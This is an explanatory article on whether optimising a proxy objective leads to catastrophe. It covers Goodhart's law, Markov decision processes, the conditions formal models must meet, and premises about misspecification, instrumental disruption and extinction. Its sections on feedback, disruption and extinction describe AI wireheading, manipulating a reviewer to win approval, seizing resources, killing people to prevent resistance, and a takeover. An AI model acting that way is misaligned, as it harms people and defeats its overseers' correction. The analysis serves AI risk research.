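# Formal models for testing whether optimising a proxy objective leads to catastrophe

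## The hypothesis and the terms needed to state it

Extinction-level Goodhart's law is the hypothesis that almost any goal people might specify would end in human extinction if an agent pursued it far enough. It condenses an older argument about artificial intelligence (AI) that people cannot write down exactly what they want, that a powerful system will pursue what they did write down, and that pushing the world far enough towards the wrong target leaves nothing for people to live on. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, stated the hypothesis under this name and took no position on whether it is true. They asked which formal models, meaning mathematical descriptions precise enough to support proofs, could help test it.

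### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it "for control purposes". It is commonly shortened to "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

In 2009, for example, the New Zealand government set a target that 95% of emergency department patients should leave within six hours, for home, a ward or another hospital. *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target* (Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues, 2019) follows four hospitals through the change. Staff at all four sometimes recorded patients as having left while they were still in the department, and moved patients who were close to the limit into short-stay units or observation beds, where the limit no longer applied. With accurate records, about one in ten of the stays recorded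 as 360 to 369 minutes should be exactly 360, but at one hospital the share reached 24% in 2011. Another hospital raised its official score from 55.5% to 97.8% in three and a half years, partly by counting patients who passed straight through to the short-stay unit.

Tenbensel and colleagues report that the real improvements for patients came in the first 18 months, before the gaming intensified, and they doubt that hospitals would have made those improvements without the target. So the measure was a decent guide under mild pressure but became less reliable as the pressure increased.

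*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that can produce this pattern. In the regressional kind, the measure equals the real goal plus random noise, so selecting the highest scores selects for lucky noise as well as merit. In the extremal kind, the measure tracks the goal over the ordinary range but departs from it outside that range, as a wind gauge may read too low in winds beyond its design limits. In the causal kind, someone acts on the measure in a way that breaks its link with the goal, as when a teacher alters test scores without improving what students know. In the adversarial kind, other agents exploit the measure for their own aims, which is roughly what the hospital staff did.

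These differ considerably in how worrying they are. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model of regressional error, selecting for a high score still raises the expected value of the real goal, but by less than it raises the score. Goodhart's law in its everyday sense therefore does not imply extinction without further assumptions about the agent and the world.

### Agents, environments and objectives

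An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. The environment is the part of a model that fixes which states exist and how actions change them. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) illustrate the usual way of modelling the two with a man playing a video game. He repeatedly presses buttons and the game sends back a picture, but he sits outside the game and nothing in it can alter him. They call such agents "dualistic" and point out that a real agent is part of the world it acts on.

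The true objective is what the people who give the agent its goal actually want. The proxy objective is the imperfect stand-in that the agent receives and optimises. Manheim and Garrabrant write both as functions of the state of the world. G(s) is how good state s is, and M(s) is the score the proxy gives it. For the New Zealand ministry, G was something like prompt and decent care, and M was the recorded share of patients who left within six hours.

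A standard way to put all this into mathematics is the Markov decision process. It consists of

- a set of states and a set of actions;
- probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s;
- a reward function R(s), which gives each state a number;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy π is a rule for choosing an action in every state. Its value is its expected total discounted reward, V(π) = E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …], and an optimal policy is one with the highest possible value. To study a proxy, a modeller keeps the states, actions and probabilities fixed and calculates each policy's value twice, once with G as the reward and once with M.

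A toy case with invented numbers shows how the proxy and the true objective can diverge. A patient has been in the department for five hours and fifty minutes, and the agent can either look for a bed or stop the clock. If it looks for a bed, the patient leaves in time with probability 0.6 and late with probability 0.4. If it stops the clock, the record shows a timely departure but the patient keeps waiting. The true objective gives 1 for a real departure in time and 0 otherwise, while the proxy gives 1 for a recorded departure in time and 0 otherwise. Looking for a bed has an expected value of 0.6 under both objectives, while stopping the clock has a value of 1 under the proxy and 0 under the true objective. An agent that chooses between the actions by tossing a coin achieves an expected true value of 0.3, and one that optimises the proxy perfectly achieves 0. The better optimiser therefore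 does more harm, although the proxy is accurate whenever nobody stops the clock.

Optimisation power is how far an agent can push the world towards states its objective ranks highly. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) proposed counting the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one achieved, dividing by the number of possible outcomes, and expressing the fraction in bits (the negative logarithm to base 2). If an agent achieves the second best of eight outcomes, the fraction is 2/8, which is 2 bits. The best of eight is 3 bits, and a one-in-a-million outcome is about 20 bits.

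This measure depends on a baseline, because someone has to decide how likely each outcome would be without the agent. It also uses only the order of outcomes. The second-best of three outcomes scores the same number of bits whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. The review *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) tries several repairs and finds a flaw in each. One measures every outcome against the worst possible one, so adding a disaster that has no chance of happening changes the result. In another, multiplying all the utilities by ten multiplies the measured power by ten, though it ought to make no difference. Since there is no agreed unit, anyone making a claim about "how much" optimisation is dangerous has to specify a scale. Claims about unlimited power avoid most of these problems. In a finite Markov decision process, for instance, pursuing a goal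 to the extreme can mean following an optimal policy for it.

### The limit version and the quantitative version

These terms allow a more careful statement of the hypothesis, though Kovarik and colleagues deliberately leave it loose and put off a formal definition. They use "goal" broadly, to include anything that settles which actions are best, even a moral rule that doesn't compare outcomes. "Virtually any" must allow for exceptions. An agent whose only goal is to switch itself off at once has nothing more to optimise, and an agent that regards every course of action as equally good has no reason to disturb anything. A complete and correct statement of human values would be another exception, if someone could write one. "Extinction" is meant literally, whereas many of the theorems in this field concern catastrophe in a weaker sense, an outcome whose true value falls below a threshold defined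 separately in each model.

The limit version of the law, which concerns only unlimited optimisation power, is that optimising almost any goal hard enough leads to extinction. Kovarik and colleagues call this the "weak version". El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) use "weak Goodhart's law" differently, for the case in which over-optimising a measure is merely useless for the true goal. A quantitative version would estimate how far a particular goal can be optimised before the results turn bad, and how that amount changes with the quality of the specification.

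It is easy to slide from the limit version to something much stronger, because two different claims sound alike in English:

- For every misspecified goal, some amount of optimisation power is dangerous.
- Some amount of optimisation power is dangerous for every misspecified goal.

Let D(M, p) mean "optimising proxy M with power p ends in extinction". The limit claim is then ∀M ∃p D(M, p), and the claim of a common threshold is ∃p ∀M D(M, p). The two claims differ only in the order of the quantifiers ∀ ("for every") and ∃ ("there exists").

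Suppose there is an infinite list of misspecified goals, and goal number i is safe below power 10 × i and dangerous at that level and above. The limit claim is true here because each goal is dangerous once power is high enough. But the claim of a common threshold is false, because there is no level of power at which every goal is dangerous. At power 1,000, for example, goal 101 is still safe, since it only becomes dangerous at 1,010. Any higher threshold fails for the same reason, because some goal further down the list is still safe at that level.

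If the list ends at goal 100, power 1,000 is dangerous for every goal on it, and both claims are true. But the figure of 1,000 is of little use, because it comes entirely from the goal that takes the most power to become dangerous. For a developer who has picked goal 1, power is already dangerous at 10. The developer needs to know the smallest dangerous amount for the chosen goal, and only a quantitative version supplies that.

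Suppose the list ranks goals by how carefully they are specified, with the crudest first. In the endless list, a more carefully specified goal always lets the agent safely have more power, and doubling the goal's number doubles the safe amount. If instead every goal on the list became dangerous at power 10, no improvement short of perfection would raise that limit. The limit version of the hypothesis is true in both cases, but they call for opposite policies.

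A quantitative version would also have to separate several thresholds for a single goal. Let the true value of the outcome at power p be 6p − p², again with invented numbers. Value rises to 9 at p = 3, then falls with further optimisation. At p = 6 it is back to 0, the same as with no optimisation. Suppose extinction occurs at p = 10, where the formula gives −40. An operator who raises the power slowly and watches the results gets plenty of warning between 3 and 10, and could stop, improve the goal and start again. If the formula held up to p = 3 and extinction came immediately after, the same operator would see only improvement until it was too late. The limit version is compatible with both curves.

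A person can therefore accept the limit version and still doubt that AI is dangerous in practice. *Formalising Catastrophic Goodhart*, an overview of posts that accompany the paper by Kovarik and colleagues, gives the plainest reason, which is that one may expect the required degree of optimisation to be out of reach. Kovarik and colleagues call the weak version a conservative claim that a person sceptical of AI risk overall could agree to. A doubter might add that developers can choose goals that do not reward unlimited effort, or correct a goal repeatedly as faults show up.

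Kovarik and colleagues point out that a procedure for updating a goal can itself become the target, so repeated correction is not automatically exempt from the law. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, trains a system towards outputs that people rate highly. Carried on indefinitely, it amounts to maximising long-run human approval, which is another proxy. This argument leaves open the quantitative question of whether correction works well enough at the levels of power that developers will actually reach.

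Rejecting the limit version would not show that optimising a proxy is safe in practice. If half of all goals were harmless at any level of power, the limit version would be false, but safety would still depend on which half the developers drew from.

### Why look for a theoretical test

Kovarik and colleagues argue that nobody should test the hypothesis by direct experiment, the usual way to settle a disputed claim about machines, unless they are already confident it is false, because a positive result would kill everyone. Gathering indirect evidence is also dangerous, though less so, because it typically requires building powerful AI, and if the risk is real, each step towards doing so adds to it.

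Researchers can still experiment on weaker systems, and have measured how far particular machine-learning systems suffer from Goodhart's law, but it is difficult to extrapolate from the results to more powerful systems. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the four mechanisms tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimisation, with the regressional kind first and the adversarial kind last. They also note that in the extremal kind a proxy may show no sign of failure under weak optimisation. If they are right, good behaviour under weak optimisation is poor evidence of good behaviour under strong optimisation. The argument for theory requires only that experiments become impossible or dangerous before they reach the case in dispute.

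A theoretical treatment also lets Kovarik and colleagues set aside forecasting AI capabilities, which they regard as a separate problem. They assume an agent capable of arbitrarily powerful optimisation and take no position on whether such an agent is realistic. A proof of the limit version would therefore not, on its own, establish when a catastrophe would happen or how likely it is.

They also limit their scope to the accidental development or deployment of an agent whose goals differ from what its designers intended. They exclude misuse, where people deliberately use AI for harm, and systemic risk, where harm builds up across a whole society, as when the world grows steadily more chaotic until nobody can steer it. They expect that a similar study of systemic risk would meet some of the same obstacles, because human goals would be just as complex and physical objects just as easy to take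 apart. For the accidental case, they list conditions that a model must meet to be informative about the argument for extinction.

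## How an inaccurate model can still test an argument

Kovarik and colleagues use an invented dispute about a rocket to explain how they derive these conditions. *Which Model Properties are Necessary for Evaluating an Argument?* (Kovarik and Mattsson, 2024) describes the dispute in more detail. They took the setting from *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a dialogue published by the research institute MIRI, but use it to make a different point.

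### The rocket and the moving Moon

Alice has built a rocket that cannot steer after launch. She has pointed it at the Moon and is sure it will land there. Bob thinks it will miss, and of the many arguments he could give he picks a simple one:

- The rocket points at the Moon at the moment of launch.
- The Moon moves.
- By the time the rocket could reach the place where the Moon was, the Moon will have gone.

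Alice finds this plausible, but it doesn't prove that the rocket will miss, because a fast enough rocket would arrive before the Moon had moved out of the way. The two agree to settle the matter with a mathematical model, then have to choose one.

A model that predicted the rocket's actual flight might need physics and mathematics that neither Alice nor Bob understands. Kovarik and colleagues add that the debate might even be taking place before anyone has invented calculus. So Alice and Bob look for a model that only has to represent what Bob's argument is about: the rocket's direction, the Moon's changing position, and the time the rocket takes to get there. A model with a fixed Moon can't test his argument, because it leaves out the motion on which his objection depends, and so every well-aimed rocket hits, however slow it is.

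Now suppose the Moon moves, but the model is otherwise still crude. It is flat and has no gravity, and the Moon travels in a straight line at right angles to the rocket's path. According to NASA's *Moon Lithograph*, the Moon is on average 384,400 km from Earth and completes an orbit in 27.32 days, so its speed is about 1.02 km per second. A rocket flying at a steady 11 km per second needs nearly ten hours to reach the point Alice aimed at, and in that time the Moon's centre moves roughly 36,000 km.

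That suggests the rocket will miss, but we can't conclude this from the model until we add the Moon's size. If the Moon were 80,000 km across, it would still cover the point Alice aimed at, and the rocket would hit it. The Moon's actual diameter is about 3,475 km, so it has moved about ten times its own width and the rocket misses.

The rocket hits the Moon when u × d/v is less than r, where d is the distance to the Moon, v is the rocket's speed, u is the Moon's speed and r is the Moon's radius. With the real figures, this requires a rocket speed above about 226 km per second. At 300 km per second, the flight takes 21 minutes and the Moon's centre moves about 1,300 km. That is less than the Moon's radius of 1,737 km, so the rocket hits it off-centre. A modeller who treated the Moon as a point would find that the rocket misses at every speed, and would wrongly agree with Bob about the fast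 rocket.

Even with the diameter included, this model is too inaccurate for navigation. But it is good enough to test Bob's argument against the slow rocket, because the margin is so wide. Correcting its largest omission would also strengthen Alice's case, since Earth's gravity would slow a real rocket and give the Moon more time to move away.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

The model without the diameter meets every condition that Alice and Bob drew from Bob's argument, but it is still uninformative. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, since a model that fails one of them cannot test the argument, while a model that meets them all may still lack something that decides the answer. Kovarik and Mattsson know of no general procedure for finding a sufficient model, and Kovarik and colleagues deliberately don't attempt a complete list of conditions for the case of AI. They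 aim to rule out unsuitable models quickly and to get a better idea of what a suitable one would look like. More than one model may be suitable. For example, a three-dimensional simulation of the solar system with Newtonian gravity would serve Alice and Bob as well as the flat model with the diameter added.

Kovarik and colleagues apply the same procedure to an argument for Extinction-level Goodhart's law. They give a reason for each premise and derive from it the condition a model must meet to test that premise. For instance, one premise is that a misspecified goal gives an agent an incentive to disrupt its surroundings, because almost anything can be taken apart for resources. A model can therefore test this premise only if things in it can be taken apart. A theorem about a model where nothing can be taken apart may be correct, but it has no bearing on this premise.

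Kovarik and Mattsson think researchers often overlook this. Kovarik recalls reviewing papers that drew strong conclusions about a phenomenon from a model that couldn't express a process the phenomenon depends on, though the post gives no examples. They also make the much broader claim that, at least for the arguments they know of, basically all the formal models AI researchers have historically used are uninformative about AI risk for this reason. Establishing that would require checking the models individually.

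### Testing an argument and testing its conclusion

Alice and Bob are testing Bob's argument, which is a narrower task than finding out whether the rocket will land. If the rocket flies at 300 km per second, Bob's argument fails, but the rocket may still explode on the way or collide with a satellite. The argument can also hold in the model while the rocket lands for an unrelated reason. Kovarik and Mattsson give the example that the Moon might turn out to be a powerful magnet for rockets. They concede that testing single arguments is therefore unlikely to lead people who start from different assumptions to agree on difficult topics.

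Assessing an argument can be much easier than assessing its conclusion. If Alice has designed the rocket badly enough, there will be many separate reasons why it must miss, and she and Bob can choose the one that is easiest to check. They don't need to learn chemistry and work out whether the fuel would have exploded. But a model that refuted one argument for Extinction-level Goodhart's law would leave the hypothesis open, since another argument might still succeed.

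Kovarik and Mattsson use "straightforward evaluation" to mean building a model of the processes that the argument describes, putting in the relevant data and seeing what comes out, without trying anything clever. They attach two caveats to the term and expect most disagreement with their post to come from different readings of it.

The conditions a model must meet depend heavily on how someone phrases the argument. If Bob had said only that "the rocket will miss because the Moon moves", the model would need only an object that represents the Moon and can move. Even a model with no rocket would meet that condition. Only the longer version, with its claim about what gets there first, requires the model to track time.

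The word "extinction" raises the same difficulty. A reader of the post in which Kovarik and colleagues announced their paper argued that an AI with no concern for people might keep them alive if it expected to meet another AI that would give it something in return. If extinction means the death of literally everyone, the reader argued, a model without such incentives is as useless as one with a fixed Moon. Replying to a different reader, who had questioned the focus on literal extinction, a co-author wrote that the ideas are not sensitive to the choice of outcome, because the point is to ask what a model needs to evaluate an argument rigorously. That is a fair defence of the method, although the list of conditions it produces may change with the outcome. The possible trade is perhaps more like the Moon's diameter than its motion, in that the argument for extinction doesn't rely on it but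 it could change the answer.

The other caveat is that an argument can be tested in other ways. If Alice launched the rocket and it landed, that would show, without a model, that something in Bob's argument was wrong. Extinction-level Goodhart's law should not be tested this way, because the equivalent of a launch would risk extinction. Researchers can also split an argument into independent parts and test each one separately. Bob could watch the Moon for a night to establish that it moves, and Alice could time her rocket over a measured distance, so neither test would have to represent both the Moon and the rocket. Kovarik and colleagues think AI risk might divide in a similar way, with a manageable model for each part. A condition on models therefore applies only to testing a particular argument, in a particular form, as a whole.

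### The accuracy aim

One condition, the accuracy aim, does not come from any particular argument. Kovarik and colleagues label it NC0, and it requires that someone designed or chose the model mainly because it describes the phenomenon under study reasonably accurately. They intend this to be weaker than requiring accuracy itself, so the model need only be an attempt to be at least somewhat accurate. The flat model of the Moon meets this condition, but a model in which Alice made up a random number for the Moon's speed would not.

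The condition concerns how someone arrived at the model, not its contents. Kovarik and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary world that works exactly like ours, except that nobody can build advanced AI agents. They say this model fails the accuracy aim, and would fail even if such agents turned out to be impossible, because nobody currently knows whether they are. Similarly, a Moon speed of 1.02 km per second drawn from a hat would be correct by luck and would give Bob no reason to trust the result.

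A proof is valid whatever the motives of the person who set up the problem, but it only establishes what happens inside the model. A model's history matters because people need some reason to think the model resembles the world before they apply the result there. A model that fails the accuracy aim can still support a conditional statement, such as "if the world worked like this, AI would be dangerous", but it gives no evidence about whether the world does work like this. A model built for another purpose can meet the aim later if someone else examines it and chooses it for its accuracy.

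A model's accuracy depends partly on how it is interpreted. Kovarik and colleagues give the example of the game-theoretical model of chess, which lists the positions and legal moves. It accurately describes the game people play, but it is inaccurate as a metaphor for a war between two medieval kingdoms, even though the positions and rules are the same in both uses.

### Interpretations

An interpretation makes such a reading explicit. Let Ω be the set of states in a model. An interpretation consists of another set of states, Ω′, and a function φ: Ω → Ω′ that maps each abstract state ω to the state it stands for. Ω′ can belong to a second, more detailed model, or it can be the set of possible states of the real world. Nobody can write out φ in full for the real world, so it has to be described in words. If the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on stand for apples in a box, the description might be "n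 means that there are n apples in the box". Someone who needs large numbers can add that if n is 200 or more, the box has broken and the apples are on the ground.

For chess, let φ₁ map each position to the same position in a game between two friends, and let φ₂ map it to a moment in a medieval war. The model is accurate under φ₁, but capturing a pawn only removes a piece of wood from the board. Under φ₂ people die, but the model is a poor description because real armies don't take turns moving one unit at a time. Concluding that chess is an accurate model in which people die would be a fallacy, because both claims would have to be true under the same φ, and each is true only under a different one. This mistake is easy to make with any model that has both a precise technical use and a dramatic figurative one.

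The function φ depends only on the present state, so it can miss important information about earlier states. For example, a superintelligent AI that could affect nothing except the stones on a Go board could still spell out messages to its opponent over many moves, and perhaps persuade that person to help it. No single position contains the whole conversation, so to represent this danger the modeller has to make each state an entire history of play, which vastly increases the number of states.

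An interpretation φ gives "extinction" a meaning in an abstract model. A state ω is an extinction outcome under φ if φ(ω) is a state of the world in which every person on Earth is dead. For example, if an agent moves around a board of ten squares, and one square stands for a red button that kills everyone, then the state with the agent on that square is an extinction outcome. Chess has no extinction outcomes under either interpretation, because some people survive even in the medieval war.

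We can treat a goal as a ranking of states. The goal favours extinction if there is some state ω₀ such that every state ranked at least as high as ω₀ is an extinction outcome, so every sufficiently good result by the goal's own standard involves everyone's death. The limit version of the hypothesis is that the set of goals with this property is large, in a sense of "large" that still needs to be defined.

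If a modeller skips the interpretation and simply labels some of the states "extinction", the choice of labels determines the answer, so the model settles nothing. In the ten-square example, a goal that ranks the squares without ties favours extinction exactly when its top square has that label. Each square comes top in one tenth of all possible rankings, so 10% of goals favour extinction if one square is labelled and 90% do if nine are, even though the board and the agent's moves are the same in both cases.

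Mapping the states to a second formal model doesn't solve the problem, because someone must already have defined extinction in that model. Mapping them to the real world works better, because the death of every person has a meaning that doesn't depend on a model. An interpretation also specifies what the harmless states represent, so a critic can ask whether the transitions between states match anything that could happen.

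An interpretation can still be absurd. If φ maps every state to one in which the Earth has exploded, then any state can serve as ω₀, every goal favours extinction, and the hypothesis is true of chess and even of a single coin. In a less obvious example, the states are all the infinite sequences of the digits 0 to 9. The modeller picks one sequence at random to represent utopia and lets all the others represent extinction. A person would have to specify infinitely many digits to name the safe state, so practically any goal that people could write down fails. The hypothesis is again true, but only because the modeller chose to assign the outcomes this way.

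The aim of being somewhat accurate excludes both constructions, since neither is meant to describe anything. This aim is harder to apply in less blatant cases, because "somewhat accurate" has no precise definition. The lack of a definition also affects the conjecture that the hypothesis is false in every model simple enough to analyse, which is plainly wrong unless it excludes constructions like these.

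## What the model must contain: human concepts, alterable surroundings and extinction

Kovarik and colleagues analyse an argument with four premises. Three are that people cannot specify their values perfectly, that an imperfect goal gives a powerful agent reasons to disrupt its surroundings, and that enough disruption kills everyone. The other concerns attempts to restrain the agent. The argument depends on all four, so refuting any one refutes the argument. Kovarik and colleagues consider it representative of the arguments in circulation, but don't claim that it is new or the best available.

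### Premise A1: specifications of human values will be imperfect

According to premise A1, any realistic attempt to specify human values in full will fall short, whether it states them directly or points to them indirectly. This is because concepts such as "happiness", "human" and "being alive" rest on abstractions that are hard to ground in fundamental physics and therefore hard to capture formally.

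A post that accompanies the paper splits this difficulty into several parts. Many levels of abstraction separate "alive" from anything in the laws of physics. An AI also works in its own terms, such as incoming pixels and outgoing motor commands, which match neither physics nor human concepts. Nobody is sure how to describe fundamental physics correctly. And people don't fully know what they want, which would remain a problem even if the others were solved.

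Kovarik and colleagues illustrate the premise with an AI trained to maximise the number of smiling humans. It might notice that it would score higher by filling the solar system with microscopic pictures of smiling humans. Another AI might hack itself and set the variable that records its reward to the maximum, which researchers call wireheading.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) gives much the same reason for treating a developer's stated objective as a proxy. It adds that training may fail to instil even the stated objective, so there are two separate reasons a system's behaviour can depart from what the developer wanted. Premise A1 relies only on the first, that the stated objective differs from what the developer wanted.

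Large language models seem to count against the premise. They use words like "alive" and "harm" much as people do, and nobody had to define those words in terms of physics first. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) puts this case carefully, as a criticism of researchers at MIRI who had long stressed how complex human values are. Barnett distinguishes three achievements:

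- specifying human values, which means having a function that people can consult to find out how good any outcome is;
- building an AI that understands human values, which is less useful because the AI might lie about what it knows or stay silent;
- building an AI that cares about human values and acts on them.

Barnett claims that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, goes a long way towards the first. It can classify an outcome described in words as good or bad about as reliably as an average person would. Developers could soon use a successor's ratings of outcomes as the objective of another system. He grants that this would not make any system care about the ratings. In his view, the complexity of human values shows only that machines have to learn them from data, because nobody can program them by hand.

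Barnett already accepts the familiar, and true, reply that an AI may know what people want and not care. That reply also does not defend A1, which is about the quality of the specification, not whether an AI adopts it. In the discussion that followed, one of the MIRI researchers replied, more relevantly, that answering moral questions as well as a person does is different from identifying something that remains good when a powerful agent optimises for it. People can judge outcomes that they can easily picture, but a strong optimiser may find outcomes that only look good to people.

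Suppose, with invented numbers, that a language model rates plans correctly except for one in every thousand, which is harmful but gets a higher rating than any good plan. An agent that looks at ten random plans and carries out the highest-rated one has about a 1% chance of doing harm. If it looks at ten thousand plans, the chance is over 99.99%, even though the ratings are just as accurate.

Barnett answered that GPT-4 is nearly as good as ordinary people at identifying what is worth optimising for, and he thinks it unreasonable to demand more than human-level moral judgement. The MIRI researcher denied that ordinary people can identify this directly. He allowed that careful people might do so indirectly, for instance by having an AI work out what they would want on reflection. But he expected worse results from an AI that consulted a language model's representation of a human, because small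 flaws in that representation could lead to large differences in the outcome.

Both sides can accept that a specification of average human quality is imperfect, but they disagree about how much the imperfection matters. The limit version of the hypothesis is about extreme optimisation, where the reply is strongest. Barnett's evidence comes from ordinary use, and he draws conclusions mainly about near-future AIs. His evidence is relevant to the quantitative version, because a specification learned from human data might withstand much more optimisation than one written by hand.

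### Revising the goal from feedback

Developers do not have to get a specification right on the first attempt. One proposal is to make the AI uncertain about its objective, and another is to keep updating the objective as people learn more. Kovarik and colleagues connect these ideas with three families of algorithms. In inverse reinforcement learning, a machine infers an objective from someone's behaviour. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person and a machine work together towards an objective that only the person knows. Reinforcement learning from human feedback relies on people's ratings.

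Kovarik and colleagues find these methods promising, apart from the problem already mentioned, that long-run human approval is itself a proxy. Optimising it can favour manipulation, as another example with invented numbers shows. An assistant can answer honestly and receive an approval score of 7 every day, or it can spend the first day making its reviewer easier to please, which scores 4 that day and 10 on every later day. Honesty scores higher over one day, by 7 to 4, but manipulation scores higher over ten days, by 94 to 70. The reviewer's later corrections won't help much, because by then the assistant has changed the reviewer.

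An assistant that considers only today's score will answer honestly, so the objection mostly concerns systems that plan ahead. *Imitation learning is probably existentially safe* similarly argues that systems which learn to imitate people pose little existential risk, and contrasts them with long-term planning agents that developers train to be as competent as possible. It cites 2022 work by Cohen and colleagues that identifies plausible conditions under which a sufficiently competent agent of this kind would probably cause human extinction. Developers who use feedback to score single answers may not be building such an agent.

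### Condition NC1: human concepts must not be basic elements

To test A1, a modeller needs a world where the true objective could be hard to specify. Kovarik and colleagues therefore require that the objects, actions and other features that represent things people care about are not primitive, meaning that they are not among the model's basic elements. Their extreme example of a failure is an environment where the agent has two actions, labelled "help" and "harm". The problem described in A1 never arises there, because the designer can tell the agent always to choose "help".

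Gridworlds, in which an agent moves between the squares of a board, usually fail for the same reason. A designer may want the agent to stay off the lava squares, and can specify this exactly because the program already defines the board in terms of "agent" and "lava square". Similarly, on the earlier board with the red button, the designer can penalise the button's square with one line of code.

Image classification meets this requirement. The usual example is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in which the basic elements are pixels. A greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 possible shades for each, can take about 10 to the power of 24,082 different forms. Some of them show a dog, but nobody can write a rule about pixels that identifies which ones. Programs have nevertheless learned to recognise dogs, which is Barnett's point on a small scale. This does not disqualify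 the model, because a suitable model must allow A1 to turn out either true or false. Researchers can test both how accurate the learned concept is on ordinary photographs and what happens when an agent searches for the picture that scores highest.

Other models capture part of the difficulty. A simulated robot that receives pixels and outputs joint movements has a different vocabulary from its designer. In many computer games, the designers want an agent to "play well" but can't define this precisely, and agents often exploit bugs instead.

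But somebody programmed each of these worlds and knows its basic laws, whereas nobody fully knows the laws of the real one. The companion post suggests having one person design the environment and a less knowledgeable person design the agent. This also helps with a more awkward problem, which is that researchers must know little enough about the true objective for specifying it to be hard, but enough to tell whether the agent did well. With two designers, the person who designs the agent can lack that knowledge while the person who designed the environment judges the result.

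### Premise A2: a misspecified goal gives reasons to disrupt the environment

An imperfect goal might still be harmless. Premise A1 could hold even if every powerful AI went wrong only by staying idle. Premise A2 is that, without additional constraints, a misspecified goal gives the agent instrumental incentives to disrupt the environment, meaning reasons to do so as a means to a further goal. These incentives arise because the agent can modify almost anything or take it apart for resources.

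Kovarik and colleagues return to the microscopic pictures of smiling people. The pictures themselves would do no harm, but the best way to make vast numbers of them may be to dismantle large parts of the Earth. Even an AI that has set its own reward to the maximum might do better still by ensuring that it survives for a long time, or by running many fast copies of itself, and for that it needs material and energy.

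Even an agent whose goal is to sit in one place for as long as possible needs resources, because it will wear out. Suppose it has a 10% chance of breaking down each year, which gives it an expected lifetime of ten years, and each set of spare parts halves that chance. One set raises its expected lifetime to 20 years, and ten sets raise it to 10,240 years. Another set would help however many it already has, so it always has some reason to take apart something else for parts. Theorems on power-seeking make versions of this idea precise.

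The most serious objection is that a powerful agent might do better by trading with people than by taking what they have. In economics, the theory of comparative advantage shows that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* argues that the theory assumes both parties will go on existing, and doesn't show that trade is more profitable than seizing the other party's land or sunlight. Horses can do useful work, for example, but their owners may still have them slaughtered if that work is worth less than their feed.

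Suppose that people live on a piece of land and can offer an AI goods worth 10 in trade, while the AI could produce goods worth 100 if it had the land. The AI gets nothing by leaving people alone, 10 by trading with them and 100 by taking the land. The objection that the AI would trade instead succeeds only if people can do something with their resources that is worth more to the AI than its own best use of them, or if the AI would lose more than it gained by taking them.

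That disadvantage could remain large for a long time. One critic of the argument for AI takeover points out that if capabilities grow gradually, AIs may spend years competing with people and with each other, and compromise would benefit them during that time. This is a reason to doubt forecasts of early disaster. But the critic allows that it may not hold at very extreme levels of power, which are the levels the limit version is about.

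### Condition NC2: the agent must be able to alter almost everything

A model can test A2 only if the agent can modify or dismantle virtually any part of the environment. Kovarik and colleagues give Gather Town, a virtual space for online conferences, as an example that fails this condition, because its many parts are inert. Smallville, a simulated town whose inhabitants are run by language models, also fails, because nobody in it can destroy the buildings.

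It is usually sensible to leave out states in which objects are destroyed. A model built to study how a robot moves between rooms needs doors that can be open or closed, but it doesn't need doors that can be destroyed. However, no agent in such a model can destroy a door, whatever its goal, so the doors' survival is not evidence against A2.

The video game Minecraft partly meets this condition. Players can break up most of the landscape and build with the pieces, but resources are much less useful for most goals there than in reality. If nothing wears out, an agent that wants to sit still doesn't need spare parts because it can't break down. Minecraft may therefore come close to meeting the condition as worded while giving the agent too little reason to dismantle anything.

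The companion post suggests adding something that works like decay. Some games already do this with constant monster attacks, which force players to gather material for defence. But a modeller can then produce any amount of disruption by adjusting the attacks. If the model is meant to be accurate, the strength of this pressure has to come from an attempt to describe the real world, or the results will only reflect the designer's assumptions.

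### Premise A3: extreme disruption kills everyone

Premise A3 is that extreme disruption of this kind would lead, directly or indirectly, to human extinction. People depend on their bodies and surroundings, which are suited to current conditions on Earth, so a drastic change to those conditions would probably be fatal.

Kovarik and colleagues also describe how an AI might kill people deliberately. People have strong opinions about what the world should look like, and would probably resist even changes that they could survive. An AI with no dislike of people might still find that killing them was the most efficient way to prevent this resistance. The paper compares this to a state executing a criminal because imprisonment would use more resources. An AI would have to share human values to some extent to confine people rather than kill them, and A1 makes that harder to achieve.

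But keeping people alive might take almost none of a powerful AI's resources. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* assumes that misaligned AIs have already seized effectively all power. It accepts that if nothing motivated the AIs to spare people, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion, which could kill them by boiling the oceans, for example. However, it estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and take well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually use. If so, very slight concern for people would be enough to protect them from this danger.

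An AI might be motivated to keep humans alive by concern left over from training, or because it expected to meet aliens who would reward it for doing so. Redwood Research puts the chance that an AI would be at least slightly motivated to do this at perhaps 85%, with a 20% chance that the motivation would not be enough, for example because the AI was impatient or rival AIs were racing each other. That gives a roughly 70% chance (0.85 × 0.8) that people would be safe from industrial expansion.

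The notes put the chance of literal extinction at 25% after including other ways people might die, such as in the takeover itself. In the remaining 75% of cases, about 35% of people die, so the expected share of people who die is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about half. The notes include a caveat that they are low-effort and that the subject is very speculative, so these figures are best read as one informed guess.

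An agent that gives human survival no weight has a reason to kill people even if sparing them would take very few resources. Let x be the share of available resources that the agent uses for its main purpose, and let L be 1 if people survive and 0 if they don't. Suppose the agent maximises the proxy M = x + wL, where w is the weight on human survival, and that sparing people uses one billionth of the resources. The agent spares them if w is greater than one billionth, but if w is 0, it gets a higher M by killing them.

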